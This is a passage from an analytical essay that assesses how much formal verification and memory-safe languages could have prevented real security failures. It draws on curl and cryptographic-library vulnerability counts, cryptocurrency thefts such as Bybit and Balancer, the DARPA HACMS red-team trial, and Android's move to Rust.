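The 65% is also less reliable than the Linux figures. Provos does not list all the breaches or report checking the models' answers against a person's. He chose the controls after the analyses were complete, so they may fit these breaches better than they would fit others. Public reports also lacked the detail about victims' internal systems that he needed to evaluate further controls, such as letting support staff open a customer's record only while working on that customer's case. A model can easily use such reports to classify a breach as one that a control could have prevented, but they don't have enough detail to show whether the company had left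 an exception that the attackers would have found.

### Flaws in curl that a memory-safe language would have avoided

Judging whether a flaw is a memory error requires much less guesswork. curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, is a good test case because its developers publish a detailed description of every known vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, estimates that the library has 30 billion installations. Almost all of curl's own code is written in C.

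A blogger who goes by Tim went through 95 of these descriptions in *Would Rust secure cURL?* (2021) and concluded that writing curl in Rust would have prevented 53 of the flaws, or 56%. Of these, 47 were ordinary memory errors. Another five were memory errors caused by integer overflows, where a number becomes too large for the space that stores it. The last came from misusing an awkward C function. For some of the flaws, Tim read only the description and not the code.

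Two months later, Stenberg (2021) did a separate count in *half of curls vulnerabilities are c mistakes* and attributed 51 of 98 vulnerabilities (52%) to C. Tim was arguing for Rust, while Stenberg opposed rewriting curl, had previously written that C was not the main cause of its vulnerabilities, and admitted he might be "biased as heck". Their results were still within four percentage points of each other, which suggests that people can identify memory errors fairly consistently even when they disagree about the remedy.

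One of the flaws on Tim's list made curl send out unrelated data from its memory. Tim thought Rust would not have helped, because the program was probably still reading from memory it was allowed to use, as in part of Heartbleed.

Stenberg's later counts show a much lower share of memory errors. *Making it harder to do wrong* (Stenberg, 2023) put the total at 61 of 150. *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, from November 2026, gives a figure for that year alone. Subtracting the first total from the second gives the middle row below.

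| Period | Vulnerabilities | Due to C | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to March 2021 | 98 | 51 | 52% |
| March 2021 to December 2023 | 52 | 10 | 19% |
| 2026, up to November | 81 | 14 | 17% |

Better programming may explain part of the fall, since the project had introduced shared code for handling memory areas and limits on the length of almost all input text. The order in which people find flaws probably matters too. Standard tools can detect many memory errors, but mistakes in a program's logic are harder to detect automatically. In Stenberg's 2021 data, memory errors and other C mistakes had been in released versions for an average of 2,421 days before anyone reported them, compared with 3,030 days for other flaws. He doubted that the difference was significant. If it is real, counts from early in a program's life will tend to overstate the share of flaws that generic proofs could exclude.

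The total also depends on who is searching and what the maintainers accept. curl's developers confirmed almost as many vulnerabilities in eleven months of 2026 as in the project's first 23 years. In November, an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 more suspected flaws. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. They had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

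Memory errors seem to make up a larger share of serious flaws than of flaws overall. OSnews' *a twenty five year old curl bug*, written when the curl project announced a flaw in December 2024, reports that they account for about 40% of all curl vulnerabilities and about half of those with high or critical severity.

Application-specific proofs could have excluded some of the remaining flaws. Tim labelled nine as logic errors involving "reuse". In most of these, curl used an existing connection or session without properly checking whose credentials it belonged to. A single property could cover them: curl never sends a request over a connection it opened with different credentials. A competent team would have had good reason to specify this, at least after the first such flaw. Neither Tim nor Stenberg looked for properties of this kind, so their figures cover roughly grade 1 and not grade 2.

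### Errors in cryptographic libraries and in their use

Encryption code is a popular target for formal verification because it is compact and usually has a precise mathematical specification. But many encryption failures happen outside that code. *Why does cryptographic software fail?* (Lazar, Chen and colleagues, 2014) examined 269 vulnerabilities labeled "Cryptographic Issues" from January 2011 to May 2014. Only 17% were in cryptographic libraries, and the rest were in applications, whose programmers had typically misused a library or failed to use encryption at all.

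In 79 cases, an application sent, stored or logged sensitive data without encrypting it. In 42, the application did not properly check that a server's security certificate was genuine. Another 25 applications had secret keys written into their code, where attackers could find them. A proof that the library encrypts correctly would have prevented none of these flaws, but a proof about the application might have prevented some if its developers had specified that it must encrypt the data or reject a bad certificate.

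Only seven flaws were in the implementations of basic algorithms, and only one of those was a logical error. Lazar and colleagues concluded that new techniques for verifying these algorithms "would not greatly increase security". They saw more promise in preventing errors in protocols, the procedures by which two computers set up a secure connection. Only 39 flaws were of this kind, but each could affect every application that used the library. In one of them, a programmer at Apple apparently duplicated a line reading "goto fail", which made the software skip part of a certificate check. This left millions of devices open to impersonation attacks for over a year. A specification would obviously require the check to accept only valid signatures, so this is a clear grade 2 flaw.

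The study excluded Heartbleed because its official label was a buffer error, not a cryptographic issue. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) avoided this problem by selecting vulnerabilities by software instead of by label. It covered all 312 vulnerabilities published from 2010 to 2020 for eight cryptographic libraries written mainly in C or C++. Among those with a classification, 37.2% were memory errors and 27.2% were cryptographic. Among the most severe, only 4% to 11% were cryptographic, depending on the version of the severity scoring system.

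An updated analysis, *Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024), found that memory errors caused or worsened 48.4% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ libraries. This share is higher than in the earlier analysis, perhaps partly because it includes flaws that memory errors only made worse. Side channels, such as timing, accounted for 19.4% of flaws across all the libraries, and a proof that a library always computes the right answer does not rule them out.

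The two groups of researchers place the problem differently because they measured different things. Lazar and colleagues looked at where cryptographic mistakes occur and found most of them in applications. Blessing and colleagues looked only at flaws in cryptographic libraries, which often came from ordinary memory handling. In both cases, proving only that the mathematics is right would leave most of the flaws in place. A generic proof of the whole library would exclude many more of the flaws that Blessing and colleagues counted, but few of the mistakes in applications.

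Deleting code also removed many flaws from these libraries. After Heartbleed, two teams made their own versions of OpenSSL and cut features they did not need. Blessing and colleagues checked 59 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that became known after the split. LibreSSL had removed 22% of the code and avoided 15 of the vulnerabilities (25%). Google's BoringSSL had removed 70% and avoided 24 (41%). Unlike the seL4 system in the Linux study, both libraries exist. However, BoringSSL serves only Google's own products, and other users may need the features it lacks.

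### Assumptions behind these figures

The studies generally assume that everyone adopts the remedy and uses it well. The Linux study assumes that services stay strictly separate and that the application protects itself by encrypting and signing the data it hands to them. Biggs and colleagues acknowledge that this is a best case, since most existing applications don't encrypt and sign their data this way. Heiser conceded in reply to a reader that keeping a real system modular might be harder than expected, although he thought the risk was low.

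Companies have similar trouble with egress control. Provos calls it straightforward for a new system, but an existing service may contact some addresses only once a month. If the company leaves one of these off the approved list, the service can break, so engineers are reluctant to add the control later.

curl's experience with Rust shows that users may not want a safer replacement even when one is available. The project offered an optional component that used Rust to handle web requests, but abandoned it after four years, as Stenberg describes in *dropping hyper*. More recently, AI agents turned curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust for a reported $8,600. The work took a little over three weeks. In that time, according to Stenberg, the original project fixed more than 200 bugs, and none of those fixes were in the new version. AI has made the translation cheap, but someone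 still has to maintain the result and persuade people to switch to it.

A list of past flaws also can't show what new flaws a remedy would introduce. Programs written in memory-safe languages still have some memory errors, for instance. *Memory-Safety Challenge Considered Solved?* (Xu and Chen, 2020) examined 186 reports of such bugs in Rust programs and found that all of them required "unsafe" code, where programmers can do things Rust cannot check. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), an AI audit of the Linux kernel's Rust layer found 15 problems in under two hours. In 11 of them, code that used only supposedly safe functions could still cause undefined behaviour, the category that includes memory errors. The paper did not show that an ordinary program could trigger any of the 15, so they are bugs but not known vulnerabilities. Still, a study that credits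 Rust with preventing every memory error slightly overstates Rust's benefit.

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by building the safer program and attacking it. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) tested old vulnerabilities on translated interpreters, which are programs that run code in a particular language. In the memory-safety cases, the translated versions no longer corrupted memory. They ran normally, exited cleanly or failed in a less dangerous way, such as by running out of memory. Two vulnerabilities remained, and both let an attacker crash the program by making it call itself too many times. Researchers have also run existing checking tools on blockchain programs that thieves had attacked, rather than assuming an ideal tool.

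Testing also reduces the influence of authors who have a stake in the remedy. Heiser had spent about 25 years improving microkernels and called the use of Linux in security-critical systems "professional malpractice." The other two scorers were undergraduate students working on the same study. Independent scoring would have caught careless mistakes, but not bias from a shared expectation that microkernels are safer. Provos had helped develop controls of the kind he evaluated. These stakes don't make the results wrong, but nobody without a stake in either remedy has published a second set of scores, as Stenberg and Tim in effect did for each other.

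Finally, these studies treat each flaw or breach separately, as if an attacker who failed once would give up. Provos compares this to calling a house 90% secure because nine of its ten doors are locked, even though a burglar will use the unlocked one.

Suppose, as in the Linux results, that a verified system has a 40% chance of eliminating each critical flaw, independently of the others. An attacker who knows one flaw would fail 40% of the time, but an attacker who knows three, any of which is enough, would fail only about 6% of the time (0.4³). A 40% reduction in flaws could therefore prevent far more than 40% of attacks if attackers need to chain several flaws together, or far fewer if they can choose among them.

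## Thefts from blockchain systems, where losses are recorded

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. The program can hold money and pay it out by its own rules, without a bank approving each payment. In decentralised finance (DeFi), people trade, lend and borrow through such programs instead of through companies. Thefts from these systems are unusually useful for judging what proof could have prevented, because the code is often public, the blockchain records how much the thieves took, and companies already sell formal verification of smart contracts.

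These thefts differ from most security incidents. A stolen key or a flaw in a smart contract can let a thief take millions of dollars within minutes, whereas intruders at an ordinary company usually have to sell data or demand a ransom to make money. The results below therefore may not apply to hospitals or retailers.

### Most thefts exploit code, but most of the money is lost in other ways

*H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026), a report from the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, counts 207 thefts in the first half of 2026, with total losses of $972 million. Attackers exploited smart contracts in 125 of the thefts, or 60%. Compromised infrastructure, chiefly stolen keys, accounted for about 15% of the thefts but 76% of the money.

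TRM Labs does not give the share of the money taken through smart-contract exploits, but it can be at most about 22%, because $24 million of the remaining 24% went to attackers who used physical force.

The gap exists because a few thefts are far larger than the rest. The median theft cost about $219,000 and the average $4.7 million. Two thefts in April, from the DeFi services Drift and KelpDAO, accounted for $577 million, or 59% of the half-year's total. Unchained reports a separate count by the security company Blockaid, which attributes 74% of the money to compromised keys, credentials and supporting systems, so the result doesn't depend on one company's records.

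Neither of the April thefts looks like one that provably correct code would have prevented. At Drift, attackers spent weeks deceiving the people whose signatures controlled the money, according to Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification. KelpDAO's bridge, a service that moves assets between blockchains, accepted a transfer once a single verifier had confirmed it, so the attackers had only one check to defeat. At the time, 47% of applications on LayerZero, the messaging system the bridge used, had the same single-verifier setting. The theft belongs in grade 4 if KelpDAO chose the setting, but grade 3 fits better if LayerZero supplied it as the default.

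The largest cryptocurrency theft on record came six months later, on 29 October 2026, when thieves took about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises the company's account. In September, the attackers gave a software engineer a fake job interview and an assignment to download that contained malicious code. They went from the engineer's computer to two others, stole employees' credentials, and used Binance's internal signing service to authorise the first transfers.

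That account puts the theft in grade 4, and TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* also points to compromised signing systems. However, Binance published its findings before its investigation was complete and did not explain what it called "an advanced transaction-authorisation method". A flaw in the signing software could have played some part.

Adding Binance to TRM's figures for the first half of the year would raise the total to about $7.3 billion and reduce the smart-contract exploits' share from at most 22% to at most 3%, with no change in the quality of smart contracts. Large thefts have dominated losses for years. According to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, five thefts that TRM classes as infrastructure compromises account for $9.1 billion of what North Korea has stolen since 2017.

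These are gross losses. Currency issuers and a blockchain's security council froze nearly $2.7 billion after the Binance theft, so the final loss may be much smaller.

### Losses within decentralised finance

Code flaws appear far more important if we leave out exchanges, companies such as Binance that hold customers' money. Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* counts only losses from DeFi protocols, which are sets of smart contracts that each provide a service. These losses fell from $2.62 billion in 2022 to $534 million in 2024, then rose to $680 million in 2025. Flaws in the logic of individual protocols caused 89% of the 2025 losses, or about $605 million.

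Exchanges and other custodians lost more than $1.8 billion in the same year, mostly through stolen keys. If we include these losses, the same $605 million is only about 24% of the total. Immunefi has good reason to count them separately, since it wants to compare the security of different blockchains, and an exchange's poor handling of its keys has little bearing on that. But to estimate how much theft provably correct code could prevent, we need to count both groups.

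| What is counted | Period | Share due to flaws in smart contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of thefts (TRM Labs) | First half of 2026 | 60% |
| Money stolen (TRM Labs) | First half of 2026 | At most 22% |
| The same money plus the Binance theft | First half of 2026, and 29 October | At most 3% |
| Money lost by DeFi protocols (Immunefi) | 2025 | 89% |
| The same money plus losses at exchanges and custodians | 2025 | About 24% |

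The 89% may not last, even within DeFi. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) cites the auditing company QuillAudits, which counted $935 million lost in 87 DeFi thefts in the first half of 2026. Drift and KelpDAO are DeFi protocols, and their $577 million would be 62% of that sum. Code flaws could then account for at most 38% of DeFi losses in those six months.

Most of the fall in DeFi losses since 2022 came from bridges, which accounted for 73% of losses in 2022 (about $1.9 billion) and 3% in 2025 (about $20 million). Losses everywhere else hardly changed, from roughly $710 million to $660 million. Stolen keys caused some of the bridge thefts and code flaws caused others, so neither the overall fall nor the fall in bridge losses is a reliable measure of code quality.

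There is better evidence of progress against particular types of flaw. According to Immunefi, two well-known attacks, re-entrancy and price manipulation using very short loans, together fell from nearly 19% of DeFi losses in 2022 to under 1% in 2025, as developers adopted standard defences. Most of the remaining flaws are specific to one application. The total value in DeFi also grew over the period, so even constant losses would mean that a smaller share of the money was being lost. Immunefi sells security services to DeFi protocols and has an interest in showing improvement, but its data come from DefiLlama, a separate service.

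Each share in the table is an upper limit on the losses that proof could have prevented. The categories "smart-contract exploit" and "protocol logic" describe where the attack took place, and both can include contracts that did exactly what their designers intended.

### What five detection tools would have caught

In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security*, Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues tested how many past attacks existing tools could have prevented. They studied 127 attacks that cost $2.33 billion in total, excluding thefts that involved neither a smart contract nor the rules of a DeFi protocol. From 75 security tools, they selected five that could run without a description of what the contract was supposed to do, and ran them on the exploited contracts.

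The tools caught the relevant flaw in 11 attacks, which had caused $149 million in losses, about 6% of the total. The paper gives this as 8% of the attacks, but it is closer to 9%. Slither alone found ten of the 11. The tools missed the flaws in another 21 attacks, even though at least one tool was designed to detect each type.

All 11 were re-entrancy attacks. Suppose an attacker deposits 10 coins in a contract and then requests them back. The contract is written to send the coins first and then set the attacker's balance to zero. The attacker can receive the coins through a second smart contract, whose code runs when money arrives and immediately requests the 10 coins again. The first contract has not yet updated the balance, which is still 10, so it pays a second time. The attacker can repeat this until the contract is empty. Updating the balance before sending the coins prevents the attack.

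A tool can look for this mistake without knowing what the contract is for, because paying before updating the balance is dangerous in almost any program. The tools detected the flaws behind 11 of the 13 re-entrancy attacks in the dataset. They also produced 71 other re-entrancy findings, some of them false alarms or flaws that no one could exploit. The 11 attacks count as preventable only if the developers would have picked out the important warning.

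Most attacks involved something the tools could not recognise. In 42 cases, the contract lacked a necessary check or piece of logic. For example, a lending contract should stop borrowers from withdrawing their security while they still owe money. If the programmer forgets this check, the remaining code can look normal. Without information that the contract makes loans, a tool cannot distinguish it from a program that simply lets people withdraw their deposits.

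The 8% is therefore not an estimate of what formal verification could prevent. Detection tools search for signs of known mistakes and, unlike a proof, can miss a flaw of the type they look for. None of the five tools had a specification of what each contract was meant to do, so the result mainly shows how little protection such tools give without one.

Chaliasos and colleagues also considered tools that do take such statements, including formal verification and a form of random testing that checks stated properties. They concluded that these tools might have prevented 47 attacks (37%), which caused $1.1 billion in losses, nearly half of the total. They did not run the tools. Instead, they counted the attacks labelled as missing logic, missing checks or logic errors, and they left the question of how hard the specifications would be to write to future work.

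Their combined figure for both kinds of tool, 75 attacks or 59%, is even more generous because it appears to include all 32 attacks that the automatic tools were designed to detect, not just the 11 they caught. Counting only those 11 gives at most 58 attacks, or 46%.

In another 29 attacks, the attackers manipulated prices. A lending contract may look up the price of a currency in a small market on the same blockchain. An attacker buys enough of the currency there to drive the price up, then borrows against the inflated value. If the specification says "lend up to 80% of the collateral's current market price", the contract has followed it. This is a grade 3 flaw unless the designers had required a price that one trader can't move. That requirement is now common enough that many of these attacks would be grade 2 if they happened to a new protocol.

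Practitioners disagree about who should write these specifications. In the same study's survey of 49 developers and auditors at leading protocols and auditing firms, 40% said developers were responsible for writing properties, 20% said auditors, 29% said both, and the rest were unsure. Only 59% of developers and 48% of auditors used any tool that could detect logic errors.

### Bybit: three valid signatures on the wrong transaction

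In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, roughly two-thirds of all cryptocurrency stolen in the first half of that year. Bybit kept the money in a wallet made by the company Safe. The wallet is a smart contract that carries out a transaction once enough of its owners have signed it. NCC Group explains that Bybit's wallet needed three signatures, after which anyone could submit the transaction to the network.

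The attack began outside the contract. According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, the forensic company Sygnia found that the attackers had apparently taken over a Safe developer's computer. They then added malicious code to Safe's website, where Bybit's staff prepared and signed transactions. Hacken dates this change to two days before the theft.

When Bybit's staff started a routine transfer between two of the company's wallets, the website showed them the transfer they expected. But the transaction they signed made the wallet run code from the attackers' contract using a command called delegatecall, which gave that code the wallet's powers, including control of its money. The wallet received three genuine signatures and executed the transaction, and the attackers could then empty it.

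The central property of such a wallet is that it carries out a transaction only if the required number of owners have signed exactly that transaction. This property held throughout the theft, so proving it would not have prevented the theft. Sygnia found no vulnerability in Safe's smart contracts or source code, according to Safe's statement in DL News. Proving the website's original code correct would not have helped either, because the attackers replaced it, much as the spies did at SolarWinds. Bybit is a grade 4 case.

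A differently designed wallet might have limited the damage by blocking code from unfamiliar contracts, or by delaying large transfers for a day so that someone could cancel them. A proof could then have confirmed that the wallet always enforced those rules, but the protection would have come from the decision to include them. In terms of Buterin's proposal for a secure core and an insecure edge, the core worked correctly, but people gave it the wrong instructions because of false information from the edge.

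Early reports about the cause were partly wrong. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the attackers had compromised the signers' devices, but Sygnia later traced the attack to Safe. The grade is the same under both explanations. The article also reports that two weeks earlier, Trail of Bits researcher Josselin Feist had predicted that if a billion-dollar theft happened in 2025, the cause would be an operational security failure and not a smart contract.

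### Balancer: two proved properties and a missing third

Balancer had used formal verification, but attackers still robbed it through a flaw in its code. Balancer is a DeFi protocol that lets people exchange currencies with pools, which are smart contracts that each hold several currencies. Depositors receive pool tokens, which represent shares of a pool's contents. On 3 November 2025, attackers drained version 2 pools on nine blockchains. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the losses at more than $125 million, including some at projects that had copied Balancer's code, and reports that about $45 million was recovered.

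Certora, a company that sells formal verification, had examined these pools in 2022. In Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), the company lists the two main properties it had proved:

1. The pool tokens that users hold never add up to more than the pool's recorded total supply.
2. Nobody can create new pool tokens without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

Neither property limits what a trader pays in a single exchange, and the flaw was in how the pool calculated that payment. When a trader requested an amount of a currency, the pool first multiplied that amount by a conversion rate and rounded the result down to a whole number of the currency's smallest units. It should have rounded up. As a result, it based the price on slightly less than the trader received, and charged too little.

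The error is normally negligible. If the conversion rate is 1.1, a trader who wants 9,000,000,009 units should pay for 9,900,000,009.9, but the pool charges for 9,900,000,009, a difference of less than one part in ten billion. But a trader who wants 9 units should pay for 9.9 and pays for only 9, a discount of about 9%. According to a comment in Balancer's code, amounts were always rounded in the same direction, and "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal".

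The attackers created conditions in which the rounding error was not minimal. They first bought most of a pool's contents with pool tokens they did not yet have, which Balancer let traders owe temporarily. With very little left in the pool, they made exchanges in which the rounding error was large compared with the amounts involved. This greatly reduced the price that the pool's formula gave for its tokens. The attackers then bought the tokens they owed at this low price and kept the difference.

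Both of Certora's theorems could remain true while this happened. For example, if a pool has 100 tokens and $1,000 in assets, each token is worth $10. An attacker then makes a series of underpriced exchanges that leave $600 in the pool. Nobody has created new tokens, and users still don't hold more than the total supply of 100. But each token is now worth $6, and the depositors have lost $400.

Certora has since identified two properties that would have exposed the flaw. The first is that a trader who exchanges one currency for another and back never ends up with more than they started with. The second is that no user's action can reduce the value of a pool token. In the imaginary pool, the fall from $10 to $6 violates the second property, so an attempt to prove it would have failed.

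The company found these properties with hindsight, but older documents support a grade 2 verdict. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) describes the firm's own reviews of the protocol. In April 2021, before the flaw existed, the firm found similar rounding problems and wrote an appendix on how Balancer should handle them. In October 2021 it reported the flaw itself in a different type of pool. It could not tell whether the flaw was exploitable there, so it recorded the severity as undetermined and recommended thoroughly testing the direction of every rounding operation. In September 2022 it reviewed the pools that attackers later robbed, but the library containing the calculation was explicitly out of scope.

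A competent team that had read those reports could have specified that rounding never favours the trader. It is less clear that a team that had not read them would have done so, because Trail of Bits says the industry did not consider rounding a major risk in 2021. That changed in 2023, when attackers used a rounding flaw to completely drain another protocol, Hundred Finance. Attackers then used the same flaw against several others. By November 2025 the danger was well known, but the vulnerable pools were still running. Certora and Trail of Bits had both reviewed the protocol and had reputations to protect, but their accounts of the flaw agree.

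Writing down the right property might not have been enough. Certora's 2022 proofs replaced some of the pool's mathematical functions with simpler descriptions and relied on those descriptions being accurate. The company acknowledges that this can hide small rounding errors. If the descriptions had left out the rounding, a proof of the round-trip property could have succeeded even though the real code violated it.

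Version 3 of Balancer did not have the flaw. Its designers set an explicit rounding direction for every calculation. Certora proved that exchanging a currency back and forth never produces a gain, but only for a simplified pool, because the complete program was too complex for Certora's prover. The company relied on additional tests where a full proof was not feasible.

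## Trials and deployed systems in which kinds of flaw were ruled out

DARPA, Google, Amazon and a few others have built the safer systems that retrospective studies have to imagine. They used proof, or programming-language guarantees close to proof, in aircraft, phones, cloud services and browsers. None of their published results compares real break-ins before and after these changes. DARPA's trial recorded whether hired attackers succeeded, Google counts the memory errors found in Android, and Amazon reports the bugs it found and the checks it ran.

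### HACMS: attacking two aircraft before and after

DARPA launched its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, HACMS, in 2012. It hired a red team of professional attackers to break into several vehicles. Other teams then rebuilt the vehicles' software using formal methods, and the red team tried again. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that the red team had six weeks of unrestricted access to the original vehicles and could read all the source code and design documents. All three ran the programme for DARPA, so they had a stake in its success, but the red team also published its own report.

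The original vehicles were easy to compromise. The attackers connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. The other aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team compromised it within an hour through configuration and memory problems involving third-party components. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018) write in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the attackers could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked.

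The first rebuilt quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of new code, much of it in Ivory, a language from Galois that prevents memory errors. The engineers proved that the software was memory-safe and that it discarded any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. They also proved that every valid message reaching the aircraft would eventually take effect. The red team again had all the code and documents, and spent another six weeks trying to break in by radio without success.

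Proof was only partly responsible for this. The original quadcopter accepted unencrypted commands, so encrypting them and checking who sent them would have stopped the hijacking even without any proofs. The proofs mainly gave assurance that no message could get around the new check.

In the next, much harder test, both aircraft carried a computer that ran seL4, the verified kernel, with two separate partitions. One held the security-critical software, and the other held Linux and the unverified camera software. The red team received root access (full administrator control) to the Linux partition, as if it had already broken in. In six weeks it could not get out of the partition or disrupt the flight of either aircraft. During one attack on the quadcopter in flight, the camera software failed completely, but everything needed for flying kept working.

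In February 2017 the helicopter flew under cyberattack with a safety pilot on board. One attack came from an infected USB device of the kind a maintenance worker might plug in, and the other from malicious camera software that tried to change the route. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the pilot never had to touch the controls.

The software on these aircraft is close to the hypothetical system in Biggs and colleagues' Linux study. Nobody attacked a version with identical partitions on an unverified kernel, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the protection came from proving the kernel and how much from partitioning the software.

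Most of the software had no full proof of correctness. The helicopter's flight computer, for example, ran an unverified commercial operating system. The engineers accepted this because the seL4 computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The proofs about seL4 itself are unusually strong. They show that the kernel's code matches its specification, and that in a suitably configured system no component can read or change another's data without permission, though they do not cover leaks through timing. Boeing's own engineers did most of the work of fitting the kernel into the helicopter, so using a verified component took much less expertise than making one.

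### What the red team could not try, and what it still found

The rules excluded physical attacks, faulty hardware, radio jamming and stolen identities. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft, and they saw no straightforward defence against an attacker who takes over such a user's identity. The attackers at Change Healthcare and Colonial Pipeline got in this way. HACMS therefore provides evidence about grades 1 and 2, but almost none about grade 4.

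Within those limits, accounts of the final result differ. In Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), Cofer said the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". The red team's report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), reports an "unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but states that vulnerabilities remained.

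Part of the disagreement is about scope. Cofer and colleagues wrote that the red team found nothing exploitable in the parts of the two aircraft that they had re-engineered, while Draper Laboratory assessed whole vehicles, including ground vehicles. In the verified components, the red team found no memory corruption and no failure of isolation. The flaws that did remain were of other kinds:

- Some specifications did not express what people actually wanted. An aircraft could leave the area it was supposed to stay in, and a ground vehicle could be made to hit obstacles because the model of its braking was poor.
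- The radio links still had weaknesses, many of which the programme had decided early on not to address.
- Some engineers misunderstood what a tool guaranteed and thought they had more protection than they did.

The braking error is clearly a grade 3 flaw, since the proof was about a vehicle that could stop faster than the real one. None of the four grades describes the problem of misunderstood tools well. An engineer who wrongly believes a tool has ruled out a flaw may not look for it, so a proof can leave a system less safe than ordinary caution would have.

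### seL4 after the trial

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* lists cars, aerospace, infrastructure, defence and secure communications, and says that many other products are not or cannot be made public. This secrecy makes it impossible to calculate a rate of break-ins, because outsiders don't know how many devices run seL4 and an attack on a military system might never become public.

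Adoption also seems slow for a technique that did so well in a trial. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, from 2025, says many of the tools have passed to the armed services but calls for much broader use. The US Air Force was then planning to test such software on its Reaper drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*. In that article, McHenry, the DARPA official who predicted the virtual elimination of vulnerabilities, argued that formal methods cost more at the start but save most of the time programmers spend on debugging.

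### Android: writing new code in safer languages

Android has the best long-term record, though it relied on a language guarantee rather than proof. Around 2019, Google's Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages while leaving most of the old C and C++ in place. Google (2024) reported that the share of Android's vulnerabilities caused by memory errors had since fallen from 76% to 24%. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that it fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The counts for 2019 and 2022 below come from an earlier Google post, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

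| Year | Memory errors | Share of all vulnerabilities | Other vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | About 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% | About 160 |
| 2024 | 36, extrapolated from 27 by September | 24% | About 115 |
| 2025 | – | Below 20% | – |

Memory errors fell by 84% in five years, and the total number of vulnerabilities roughly halved. Memory errors' share of the total slightly overstates the improvement, because other kinds of flaw became more common. If the number of other flaws had stayed at 70, memory errors would have made up about 34% of the total in 2024.

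The number of memory errors can also rise while their share of all flaws falls. The Hacker News' *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (2026) reports that Google fixed 216 Android flaws in November 2026, and its *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026) reports another 85 in December. If only 15% of those 301 were memory errors, that would be about 45, more than in all of 2024. The updates may cover more components than Google's yearly figures, and better tools for finding bugs probably account for much of the increase. Both updates fixed flaws that could let an attacker run code on a phone without its owner doing anything.

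### Why new code matters more than old code

It seems odd that memory errors fell so fast when most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that most flaws are in new or recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix those in older code. If flaws survive for an average of *L* years, and their lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, the fraction left after *t* years is

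e^(−*t*/*L*).

In Android and Chromium, *L* is about 2.5 years. After five years, e^(−2), or 13.5%, of the flaws remain, so new code has about 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code.

Vander Stoep puts the historical density in Android's C and C++ at roughly 1,000 memory errors per million lines. On these figures, a team would remove about 135 errors by rewriting a million lines of five-year-old C++ in Rust, but would avoid about 1,000 by writing its next million lines in Rust instead of C++. The second option also takes less extra work, since the team has to write the new code anyway.

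The decay depends on people looking for flaws. In Stenberg's 2021 data, curl's C mistakes lasted an average of 6.6 years. With that value of *L*, nearly half of the flaws would remain after five years, and proving or rewriting old code would be worth much more. Attackers with good AI models may also find old flaws that everyone else has missed, which would make the low density of flaws in old code less reassuring than it used to be.

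### What Android's figures show about proof

Rust guarantees less than a full proof. If the byte-copying server were written in ordinary Rust, a request for 60,000 bytes would stop the program instead of leaking memory, whereas a proof would show that the program never reaches that point. Neither Rust nor a generic proof would keep Bob from receiving what was left of Alice's message.

About 4% of Android's Rust is in "unsafe" blocks. In 2025 Google found a buffer overflow in such code, in a component that reads images, and fixed it before release. Android's memory allocator would have made the flaw unexploitable. Counting this as one flaw in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, Vander Stoep estimates that the density of such flaws is more than 1,000 times lower than in C and C++. A ratio based on one flaw is imprecise, and researchers have had less time to search the newer code, but neither problem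 could account for so large a difference.

Google had no comparison group, and it improved its defences for the old C and C++ code over the same period. More importantly, these are counts of known flaws, most of which attackers never used. Most public exploits for Android's kernel rely on memory errors, but Rust reached the kernel late. Vander Stoep describes the first production Rust driver as part of the 6.12 kernel, so most of the kernel code that attackers exploit is still in C.

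The same approach can work for some grade 2 flaws. Google credits it with remarkable success against cross-site scripting. Its programmers build web pages through functions that accept only text the system has established as safe, so code with a careless mistake usually fails to compile. Someone had to define "safe" only once, rather than for each page.

### Amazon: proving things about settings

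Amazon uses proofs to check customers' settings as well as code, so proofs could prevent some grade 4 incidents. Its storage service, S3, holds files for millions of customers, and many leaks have come from folders that a customer accidentally opened to strangers.

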